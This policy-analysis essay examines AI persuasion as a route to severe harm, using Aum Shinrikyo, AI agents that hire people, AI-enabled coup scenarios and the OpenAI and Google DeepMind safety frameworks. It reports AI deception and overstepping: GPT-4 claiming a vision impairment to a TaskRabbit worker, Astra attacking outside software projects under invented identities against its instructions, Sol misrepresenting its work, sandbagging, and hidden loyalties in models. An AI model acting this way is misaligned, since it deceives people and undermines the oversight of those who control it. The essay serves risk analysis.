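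An AI also can't give its recruits access to places they couldn't otherwise enter. Almost anyone can walk up to a warehouse or a railway line, but usually only employees can get into a guarded laboratory or a power station's control room, and an AI would have few of them to approach.

Contacting more people also increases the risk of exposure. If one person in 100 reports the offer to the police, a recruiter who approaches ten people has about a 10% chance of being reported. With 1,000 people, a report is almost certain. A report would endanger the recruits more than the operator, who might lose only an anonymous account. But people who know about a plot don't always report it. Evans knew about the London fire in advance and told nobody.

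### AI systems that hire people

In 2023, an AI first got attention for misleading a hired worker. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside evaluators tested whether it could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. A researcher carried out GPT-4's actions in the browser. When the worker jokingly asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

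AI agents can post jobs for people on the website RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs on public view one day in February 2026. Of these, 99 came through software connections rather than the ordinary web page. This doesn't prove that an AI chose to post them, because a person can use the same connections. The median pay was $25 per worker.

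Some of the jobs were plainly suspicious, asking workers to create fraudulent accounts, impersonate people or scout locations. The site could have caught many of these, since seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 posts with only one false alarm. Workers couldn't reliably tell whether a human was hiring them, because the site labeled nearly every poster as human, including those who had used a software connection.

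The site had many willing workers but much less actual work. The 303 jobs attracted 50,953 applications, and by July the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Posters had marked only 12% of the jobs as completed, and a reporter who spent two days looking for work there earned nothing (Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026)). The company's profile at Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, lists some live uses, such as collecting data for robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

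*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) uses scenarios rather than known cases to argue that AI agents will soon be able to organize crimes by hiring people who may not know they are taking part in one. These workers might lack criminal intent, and the law doesn't recognize intent in an AI, so it could be unclear who was responsible. In the London case, the judge treated the fire as connected to terrorism even for the men who didn't know its purpose, but those men did know they were committing arson, so the case only partly answers the question.

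In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing tried and failed to persuade an outside software maintainer to accept harmful code. The closest thing to an AI recruiting someone for physical sabotage is the unproven claim that Gemini sent Jonathan Gavalas to Miami's airport.

### What unskilled recruits could and couldn't do

Many low-paid recruits could start fires, damage railways and frighten supporters of a cause, perhaps in several countries on the same night. Dozens of people could die if a fire spread to occupied homes or a train derailed. Three men damaged a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025, and a train narrowly missed the broken section. IISS warns that the Russian campaign could still cause a mass-casualty event, according to International Business Times' *Russia's Hybrid Warfare Campaign Against Europe Has So Far Failed* (2026).

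Reaching the British threshold for a catastrophe this way would be difficult. The London fire caused £1.3 million of damage, so reaching £10 billion would take about 7,700 fires like it, whereas ICCT counted 151 incidents of all kinds in four years. A state could easily pay for that many fires, which would cost about €38 million at €5,000 each. Finding thousands of crews and keeping them out of jail would be harder, because the police would respond long before the fires reached that number.

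A single recruit could do far more harm by delivering something that experts had built. The Moscow Times (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that saboteurs have sent incendiary parcels through European delivery networks, possibly as trial runs for attacks on cargo flights to North America. Lithuania and Poland charged at least 20 people over the plot. But an attack like this needs only a few couriers, and Russia found them without AI. Better recruitment would help an attacker little unless they had more weapons than people to deliver them.

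Unskilled recruits can't build a weapon that could kill thousands. That takes trained scientists who are willing to work on it together, and they won't commit to it for a few hundred euros offered over Telegram.

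## Aum Shinrikyo and persuasion as a step toward mass killing

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo persuaded trained scientists to give up their careers, hand over their savings and make weapons meant to kill thousands. On March 20, 1995, five members released sarin, a nerve agent, on Tokyo subway trains. This is the clearest known case of persuasion leading to an attack with such a weapon, but it also shows the limits of persuasion.

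### Students, scientists and savings

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. A year later a magazine published a photograph in which he seemed to levitate, which attracted many new students. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) interviewed former members, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*, the most detailed account of what followed. Asahara had about 35 followers when he founded the group's forerunner in 1986, 1,300 in mid-1987 and 4,000 by the end of 1989. At its peak the group had more than 10,000 members in Japan and another 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

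Many recruits came from universities where Asahara had lectured. Hideo Murai, a physicist at a steel company, lost interest in his job and read Aum's books on yoga and supernatural powers. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor, wanted to understand the trances he had been having. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemistry student, went to a session with a friend and felt himself leave his body while looking at Asahara's photograph. When his parents later locked him in the house, he escaped and returned to Aum.

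These men all first came to Aum before it began work on weapons in 1990. Asahara didn't need to find a chemist who was already willing to commit mass murder, because he had years to persuade one who had come for enlightenment.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, told Shainberg that nearly all of them described a feeling of great energy and missed it. Asahara also spoke plainly about how empty life was in Japan's rigid schools and companies, which made sense to young people who felt excluded from them. Lifton thinks Asahara was an effective religious teacher as well as a con man, and said "it's not always easy to tell a compassionate guru from a murderous one."

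The recruits also brought money. Members who renounced the world to live in Aum's communes gave the group everything they owned. Others paid thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood. Aum said Kyoto University had tested the blood and found unusual DNA in it, but the university had done no such test.

Asahara was bad at persuading the general public. In February 1990 he and 24 other members ran for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and he received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. An experiment that measured his average effect on Japanese voters would have found no cause for concern. Even at its peak, Aum had recruited only around one in 12,500 of Japan's roughly 125 million people. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, about a dozen insiders personally carried out its crimes, or one person in ten million.

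### Obedience and silence

In 1988 a member died by accident during religious exercises, and Asahara's inner circle secretly burned the body. One witness, Shuji Taguchi, decided to leave. Asahara had him locked in a container and sent five men to ask whether he still wanted to leave. When he said he did, they strangled him. In November 1989 members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of recruits, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

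Asahara justified the killings with a doctrine he called *poa*, under which people who opposed Aum were building up bad karma and would spend ages in hell, so killing them was a kindness that gave them a better rebirth. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* reports that Nakagawa felt elated at being chosen to help kill Sakamoto. He became depressed after the murders, and Asahara shut him for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where a video of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that this confinement had built up his trust in Asahara, and that he felt no such distress over the later violence.

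Asahara always used several people for each crime. One of Taguchi's killers, Toshihiro Ouchi, testified that they watched one another, and that each assumed somebody else would object if it was wrong. Once they had taken part, they couldn't go to the police without confessing to a murder. Years later, a doctor who released sarin on the subway said he had thought several times about stopping but couldn't go against orders (Tokyo Weekender, *On This Day in Japan Aum's Sarin Gas Attack*).

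Not all of this was manipulation. Aum kidnapped members who fled, and El-Sayed and colleagues would class the threat of being strangled as coercion. But the threats worked only because Asahara had first persuaded a few people to carry them out.

Most members never had to approve of the weapons because they didn't know about them. Some worked in the buildings where Aum made the weapons, probably without understanding what the buildings were for. Even people high in the organization seem not to have known how large the program was. The authorities were slow to investigate. Tokyo granted Aum legal status as a religion in 1989, after members besieged officials and threatened to sue. That status brought tax breaks and some protection from state interference.

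### What the weapons did

Aum released biological agents in and around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993 and apparently harmed no one. Its chemical weapons were more effective. In June 1994, members released sarin in Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a case against the group. The attack killed eight people and injured about 140, according to *Other Violent Incidents* by Japan's Ministry of Justice, though other sources report more than 500 injured. Members also attacked three people with another nerve agent, killing one.

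The subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800. A fourteenth victim, a woman whom the gas had left bedridden, died in 2020. Together, the two sarin attacks killed 22 people, about 2% of the British threshold for a catastrophe.

Asahara ordered the subway attack at two days' notice because he had learned that the police were about to raid his communes. Corker's review of *Destroying the World to Save It*, Lifton's book on the cult, quotes Lifton linking the low death toll to the poor quality of the gas. Lifton says that the group had planned to release sarin over Tokyo from the air that November, which could have killed hundreds of thousands or even millions. But Danzig and colleagues concluded that Aum's sarin factory never went into production. Nakagawa told them it would have succeeded within a few years. Nobody can check his claim, which also assumes that the police would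 have stayed away.

Asahara had nearly everything that persuasion could give him, including scientists, millions of dollars and an inner circle that would kill on his orders. The hard problem was making and using the weapons, and more converts would not have solved it.

Asahara's methods of persuasion may have made the technical failures more likely. Aum promoted people for devotion and for enduring harsh exercises, and Danzig and colleagues found that the people who ended up in charge of the weapons were badly placed to make good decisions. A follower who believes that his leader is the only enlightened man alive is unlikely to tell him that a project won't work. Secrecy also hurt the work, since Aum couldn't consult anyone outside the small group that knew.

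Bleek warns against generalizing from such an odd case. Aum is also subject to a selection effect, because people study it for having killed. For years the Japanese media searched for "the next Aum", and none of the groups they named became violent. Many groups are very good at persuading their members and never build a weapon, so skill at persuasion is a poor predictor of mass killing.

### If AI made both recruitment and weapons easier

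Aum is the best argument that manipulation matters mainly as an enabler. Asahara's persuasion by itself led to ruined families, stolen savings and several murders, but it could have led to a catastrophe only through a weapon. If so, an AI's persuasive skill matters to the extent that it raises the chance that somebody gets a weapon and uses it.

The answer depends on what else AI can do. Suppose that, without AI, 100 violent groups would each assemble a skilled team over some long period, and 2% of those teams would build a working weapon. The table uses these invented figures to show what happens if AI doubles the number of teams, the success rate or both.

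| | Teams | Share that succeed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| AI helps only with recruitment | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| AI helps only with the weapon | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| AI helps with both | 200 | 4% | 8 |

The two kinds of help multiply. Each alone adds two attacks, but together they add six.

Persuasion and technical help may also replace each other. Asahara needed a chemist because he wasn't one. If an AI could do the chemist's work, a group like Aum could skip years of recruitment. It could also keep its plans secret more easily, because it could consult a model instead of an outsider who might call the police. In that case, better technical help would make persuasion less important, and the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons would matter most.

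Recruitment would matter most in the opposite situation, where those safeguards hold. A group that can't get technical help from a model might use one to find and win over people who already have the technical knowledge. The weapons safeguards would not stop this, because the recruiting conversations need not mention weapons. Asahara's talks to his future chemist, for example, were about yoga and the soul.

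A chatbot probably couldn't do what Asahara did. He had communes, physical exercises that induced visions, a cell and a group of people who policed one another. Experiments on AI persuasion have measured changes in opinion on taxes and immigration, which mostly faded within months. By contrast, although between 80% and 90% of Aum's members left after the subway attack, about 1,600 people still practiced Asahara's teachings in 2025. An AI would more plausibly help with the early stages, though a human organization would still have to do the rest. The AI could find people like Nakagawa who are looking for an explanation of a strange experience, and talk to each of them every night.

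### Seizing power with fewer people

A coup depends on persuasion more than a gas attack does. A dozen people can attack a subway, but a would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy the ministries, officials to carry out orders, and enough of the public to keep going to work, and many of these people can refuse. As in Aum, persuasion could recruit the participants and help keep the plan secret, while the physical harm would come from other people's weapons.

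Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this check without persuading anybody. Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation, and AI systems could eventually do the work of those people. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
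- The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup once the army had deployed them.
- A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, weapons design and persuasion until they were strong enough to take over.

Persuasion appears here only as one item in a list. A general who commands obedient machines doesn't need to persuade troops to fight.

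A small calculation shows why replacing people could be so much more effective than persuading them. If each participant in a plot independently has a chance p of informing on it, the chance that nobody does is:

chance of secrecy = (1 − p)^number of participants

If a plot has 100 participants and each has a 5% chance of informing, it has a 0.6% chance of staying secret. If machines replace 88 of the participants, that chance rises to 54%. To get the same result by persuasion, the plotters would have to cut each person's chance of informing from 5% to about 0.6%. Asahara came close to that kind of loyalty in his inner circle, partly by having a man strangled. Even so, one leader who had taken part in the Sakamoto murders ran off with $1.5 million in 1990 and demanded part of it in return for his silence.

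But the argument assumes that AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, and that institutions have let it do so. Until then, plotters still need people. A small number of ministers, generals and legislators would also have to approve buying the robots, accept one company's assurances about them and agree to remove the human officers who could countermand an order. An AI or its owner might try to persuade them. The most important persuasion could therefore shift from the day of the coup to the years before it, when it would look like ordinary lobbying.

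Davidson and colleagues mainly propose rules against using AI for such purposes, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several independent parties access to the strongest systems. None of these requires measuring how persuasive a model is. A persuasion test would catch little of the danger they describe, since a robot with a hidden loyalty might be bad at conversation.

The same reasoning applies to loss of human control over AI, because an AI with goals of its own might gain power by persuading the people who decide how much freedom to give it.

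### Where to count enabling harm

Suppose a model helps a future cult leader like Asahara recruit a chemist, who then makes a weapon that kills 5,000 people. A company that sorts its risks into categories has to decide which category those deaths belong in. That decision determines which team looks for the danger and which safeguards the company adds, and it can determine whether manipulation counts as a severe risk.

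A company could count the deaths from an attack like Aum's under manipulation. Winning someone's trust over months takes much the same skill whether the aim is a cult, a coup or a fraud, so it makes sense for one team to study it. Recruitment is also the earliest point at which anyone could intervene. Aum's future weapon makers were talking to its recruiters at least a year before it had a weapons program. But almost every large crime involves persuasion. If the company attributes all the resulting deaths to manipulation, any persuasive model will look catastrophic, and the company may end up restricting conversations about meditation and loneliness that are nearly always harmless.

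Counting the deaths under the weapon or the power grab avoids this. The killing happens at that stage, its severity is beyond dispute, and a safeguard there stops attackers however they were recruited. Aum's history supports this, because technical failure limited its death toll. But weapons tests usually measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A model would pass if it refused all such help but was excellent at recruiting people who don't need that help. If the company has no test for manipulation either, nobody will have checked for this danger.

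The remaining option is to treat persuasion as a capability that contributes to the other risks, as skill at planning does. The company would measure it once and use the result in its estimates for weapons, coups and loss of control. This matches how persuasion worked in Aum, where it contributed at several stages but wasn't sufficient at any of them. The weakness of this option is that persuasion would have no threshold of its own, so it could rise year after year without obliging anyone to act, and each team working on the other risks might assume that another team was watching it.

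The invented table shows how both errors arise. AI adds six attacks in all. If the manipulation team assumes that models give no help with weapons, it finds two of them. If the weapons team assumes that models give no help with recruitment, it also finds two, so the company misses two of the six. If each team instead assumes that the other kind of help is already available, each finds four, and the company counts eight attacks instead of six.

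Double counting is the less serious mistake, since each team's figure is still a fair estimate of what its own safeguard would prevent. Removing AI's help with recruitment would cut the number of attacks from eight to four, and so would removing its help with the weapon. The figures mislead only when they are added together. Leaving attacks out of both estimates is more dangerous, because both teams can then honestly report a small risk.

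It therefore seems best to count the deaths once, under the weapon or the coup, and to have the people who assess those risks include the model's measured skill at persuasion. They could test whole scenarios in which a simulated plotter can use the model for anything, including recruitment. Such tests would be crude, because a simulated chemist may be much easier or much harder to persuade than a real one.

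## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its safety framework

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework included a threshold for persuasion, alongside those for weapons and hacking. OpenAI then removed persuasion from the framework, saying the risk didn't meet new criteria. There are good reasons not to treat persuasion like a biological weapon, but it fails those criteria less clearly than OpenAI implied.

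### The four levels of 2023

The first version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), tracked four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. The persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

OpenAI defined a model's persuasiveness by the human work it could replace. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of effort, such as holding a separate conversation with every voter. A model could produce content at any level of persuasiveness up to its own at almost no cost.

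| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI feared | If a model still scored this with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little | OpenAI could release it |
| Medium | Like a typical op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | The equivalent of a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns or scams | OpenAI could release it |
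| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | OpenAI could develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | A weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets | OpenAI could not develop it further |

OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion, one level below the point at which it would have had to hold them back.

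The framework did not define "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative. The phrase suggests someone like Gandhi or a successful demagogue, who builds a following over years. AI has since passed the medium level, because in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments it beat champion debaters rather than random people. It is unclear whether it has reached the high level, because typed conversations don't test the ability to build a movement. The critical level still looks distant, because the AI in the donation experiment raised only pence per person.

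### The 2025 revision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's.

OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This bar is higher than the British definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

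The revision also created a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It includes nuclear weapons and sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Persuasion is on neither list, though two research categories mention parts of it: social engineering under long-range autonomy, and deception under undermining safeguards.

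OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the risks need society-wide solutions. It cited its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would otherwise rely on its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

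Provenance labels might help people recognize a fake video like the one about James Talarico. They do little to prevent manipulation by a chatbot, because its users already know they are talking to an AI. Bengio and colleagues report that labeling content as AI-generated hasn't reduced manipulation. Rules about political use depend on enforcement, and four months after the revision, all four leading models in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment argued a political side when asked.

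### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm. Persuasion meets this criterion because a government could use a popular chatbot to incite violence, as Rwanda's extremists did with the radio station RTLM, or a cult could use one to recruit a chemist. These paths also require soldiers or a weapon, but the criterion doesn't require AI to cause the harm alone.

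Persuasion has the most trouble meeting OpenAI's measurability criterion, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure changes of opinion precisely, but the models that change attitudes most aren't reliably the best at changing behavior, and no feasible experiment could detect one extra attacker per ten million users. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an AI safety researcher speaking anonymously also said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

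Tests for biological weapons are indirect too. OpenAI's tests cover the stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, without anyone making one. They are still more informative than an opinion survey. A model that can't troubleshoot laboratory work probably can't help a novice much, but a model with a tiny average effect on opinions might still push one unstable man into violence.

The severity criterion requires a plausible scenario that causes thousands of deaths or equivalent financial damage. If killings by soldiers and militias count, Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of about 50,000 deaths from RTLM's broadcasts easily exceeds that threshold. If they don't, persuasion would probably fail the criterion, since even the hypothetical hundred attacks by chatbot users would kill too few people.

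A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An old kind of harm, such as propaganda for mass murder, could therefore qualify if AI lets new actors cause it or lowers its cost. States could make biological weapons long before AI, but OpenAI tracks the risk because a novice might now be able to make a known one. AI has also made persuasion cheaper. A million 15-minute conversations with the canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment would cost £35 million at their rate of £140 an hour. The computing for a million of Chen and colleagues' chatbot conversations would cost about $50,000, though finding people willing to talk would cost millions in either case.

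The remaining criterion is that the harm is felt immediately, or that no feasible measure could remedy it. Changed opinions mostly don't qualify, because they fade, and a country can rerun a tainted election, as Romania did. Whether persuasion meets the criterion therefore depends on whether the harm is only the changed belief or also what people do because of it, such as killings, which do qualify.

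OpenAI tracks the acceleration of AI research, even though faster research harms no one by itself, because a rapid acceleration could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. It calls this risk "potentially irremediable". By that standard, persuasion could also qualify for tracking because of the harm it makes possible.

There is a better argument for exclusion, which OpenAI didn't spell out. A single risk has to meet all five criteria, and persuasion tends to meet different ones in different scenarios:

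| Scenario | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government uses chatbots as propaganda for mass killing | Yes | Mostly not, since radio served the purpose in 1994 | Yes |
| A small group's chatbot inspires scattered attacks | Probably not | Yes, at that cost | The deaths are, but the model's maker can act between attacks |
| A cult uses a chatbot to recruit weapon makers | Yes, if the weapon works | Doubtful, since Aum recruited its own | Yes |
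| A ruling party slants the country's main chatbot for years | Possibly | Probably | Possibly |

A ruling party's chatbot is the best candidate for catastrophic manipulation, because a single operator would influence millions of private conversations and could weaken the elections meant to correct such abuses. This scenario is also very hard to test before release. The harm would depend on who controlled the chatbot, what other sources people had, and how persuasive the model was.

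### The case against removal

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats persuasion as mundane and reversible, and says it won't stay that way. The only technical reason he can find for dropping it is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that a framework can reasonably leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts, but argues that persuasion could prevent that response, because the people who would have to stop it "would be persuaded not to".

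He thinks this could happen well below the old critical level. At that level, an AI could convince people of almost anything, including that it wasn't dangerously persuasive, and society could not cope. If he's right, a company would have to test for the ability early, because it couldn't trust its own staff to judge a model that could persuade them.

The experiments so far don't show anything like this. Most of the effects fade, and people still disagree with chatbots. Aum is closer to what Mowshowitz describes, since some members stayed loyal even after the subway attack, but most left. So his argument is mainly about future models. A safety framework is supposed to cover those, and Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI now prepares only for dangers that somebody can describe and measure in advance. The 2023 version had a separate process to look for "unknown unknowns".

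Goldman and Kahn reported other objections in Fortune. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Harm to individual children is serious but would rarely reach OpenAI's threshold. Her point about authoritarian states is more relevant to catastrophe, since those governments can silence people who would rebut propaganda.

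Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated content, thought OpenAI was wrong to downgrade the risk as models became more persuasive, and wondered whether the company was motivated by revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies demoting risks just as their models come close to posing them. The medium ratings lend her concern some support, but they don't show why OpenAI removed the category. Under the new rules, the company can release even a high-risk model if it judges the safeguards sufficient, so keeping the category would not have automatically blocked a launch.

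### The case for a short list

Defenders of the removal usually argue that a safety framework becomes ineffective if it covers too many harms. Each tracked category needs a theory of how the harm would happen, tests for new models, and safeguards that the company checks before release. If every serious social harm had a threshold, almost every new model would cross one, and executives would get used to overriding the warnings. The staff who test for biological weapons risks would also get less attention from the rest of the company.

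Persuasion would be a likely source of such alarms because it is hard to separate from ordinary usefulness. A company can train a model to refuse a fairly narrow set of questions about pathogens, but no comparable set exists for persuasion. Models persuade mainly by offering facts and reasons, and they use the same skill to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The anonymous researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is more amorphous and ambivalent than weapons or cyberattacks, and that handling it through the terms of service seemed reasonable.

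Looking for influence operations after release also makes sense, because investigators can then see who is using a model and for what. OpenAI's February threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes several covert operations. In June the company reported banning accounts linked to China that tried to stir up American opposition to data centers. The effort achieved basically nothing, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*.

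Such investigations target OpenAI's customers. They offer little protection if the company's owner, or a government that can give the owner orders, slants the chatbot. A persuasion test before release wouldn't stop either of them, but publishing the result would at least let outsiders know how much influence the owner or government could have.

The defense is a convincing reason not to give persuasion a threshold that can delay a release, but a much weaker reason to keep it off the research list. For capabilities on that list, OpenAI commits to developing better tests, publishing summaries where feasible, and having its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, periodically review the results. Persuasion fits the description of a capability that could "contribute to severe harm" at least as well as sandbagging does. OpenAI says it still studies persuasion, but because persuasion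 is outside the framework, OpenAI doesn't have to submit the results to the group for review.

### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its safety documents in May 2026, in a separate policy called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The policy explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The definition includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to undermine democracy. The policy covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than thousands of deaths.

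But the entry on manipulation has almost no content. The other three risks each have three tiers of capability, with examples, while manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has given harmful manipulation a threshold in its main framework.

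OpenAI is now rewriting the Preparedness Framework for reasons unrelated to persuasion. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed to be approaching the critical level for cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI's August statement announcing the change, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), discusses security, monitoring and alignment but doesn't mention persuasion. In September the company was still applying the 2025 version, which its *Path to Astra* links to. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December.

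The Model Spec has changed more recently, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, now give ratings for the three tracked areas. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the GPT-5.6 models high for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below high for self-improvement. Astra became the first model at the critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it in September with additional safeguards.

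Some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover behavior related to manipulation. In long simulated conversations, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at not encouraging emotional reliance. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. These tests measure how a model treats its users when nobody has told it to manipulate them. The 2023 levels concerned how persuasive a model could be, which matters more if its operator wants to manipulate people.

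The card also describes a test by AISI in which Astra worked on difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. It sometimes attacked outside software projects, using methods that included inventing identities and making useful contributions to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Because the developers were simulated, the test can't show how often the deception would work on real people.

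## Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own safety framework. The current version, 3.1 (2026), keeps the same definition and still labels the threshold "exploratory", with a warning that research on manipulation as a severe risk is "nascent". The company runs experiments on people to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. These show that its Gemini models can change beliefs and some choices, but they provide little evidence about severe harm.

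### What the definition covers

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its conversations with people, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

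The framework gives no figure for "systematically and substantially" and no minimum time that a change must last. A model that moved nearly every user by one point would be systematic but hardly substantial. If a model turned one user in ten million into an attacker, the effect would be too rare to count as systematic, however substantial it was for that user. On a natural reading, the definition therefore leaves out the rare, extreme effects that matter most for violence.

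The framework also does not list the "identified high stakes contexts". The company's researchers have run tests in public policy, finance and health, but not in companionship, romance or mental health. The most troubling reports about chatbots have come from those last three areas, which Akbulut and colleagues name as subjects for later work.

The harm also has to come from conversations with the model. If Myanmar's army had used Gemini to write its Facebook posts, the model would not have met this definition, no matter how many people the posts helped to kill, because the readers would not have talked with it.

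"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, and "expected" means that each harm is weighted by its probability. The definition, unlike OpenAI's framework, gives no number for "severe". It also leaves unclear whether a massacre by soldiers would count as harm from the model that incited them.

Finally, the level covers misuse, which Google DeepMind defines as "threat actors" using a released or stolen model to cause harm. A government that legally ordered the company to slant its chatbot may not count as a threat actor. Google DeepMind considers its existing background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. However, xAI says someone got around its own review process to edit Grok's instructions.

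### The slow-harm argument

A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards against misuse, and Google DeepMind has to make a written case that they are good enough before it releases the model. The company also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards.

For this protection Google DeepMind uses a scale from the research organization RAND. Version 3.0 recommended security level 2 for manipulation. Version 3.1 raised this to "2+", which adds defenses against insiders and against well-resourced groups other than states. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks have the same level, but for different reasons:

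| Risk | Why a theft would matter | Why the company doesn't recommend more security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Defenses are hard to build, so a leak could do great damage | The people who would gain most from the model have limited resources and are unlikely to manage a sophisticated theft |
| Cyberattacks | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defenses and social adaptation could limit the damage |
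| Manipulation | No reason given | Harm arrives more slowly, and society can defend itself |

Models that greatly speed up AI research get level 3, and those that could automate it get level 4.

The slowness of the harm is less reassuring after a theft than after an ordinary release. A company that runs the model itself has time to notice a problem and retrain the model, but it can't retrain a stolen copy. After a theft, the argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the rest of society uses the extra time to defend itself.

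These defenses worked tolerably well in Romania. In Rwanda, RTLM broadcast for nine months before the genocide began, but the state supported the station instead of restraining it. The killing then took about three months. Propaganda can slowly prepare people for violence that then happens very fast. Level 2+ also isn't designed to stop theft by a government that has silenced its critics.

A better argument for moderate security is that a propagandist would gain little by stealing Gemini. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-source model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, and anyone can download such a model. The framework allows this kind of reasoning, because it lets the company relax security when public models with weaker protection have similar abilities. The argument would fail if a future Gemini were much more persuasive than any publicly available model.

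### No lower tier for manipulation

Version 3.1 introduced a lower set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". A model that reaches one needs proportionate safeguards. Google DeepMind set one for CBRN weapons and one for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control. It set none for manipulation or cyberattacks, though it may add more as its analysis develops.

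There is a strong case for adding a lower tier for manipulation, because many of its plausible harms are serious but not catastrophic, such as a stolen election that the courts later annul, or a few dozen attacks spread over several years. If a model could cause these harms but nothing worse, the current framework would treat its manipulation risk as acceptable, though Google's other safety policies would still apply.

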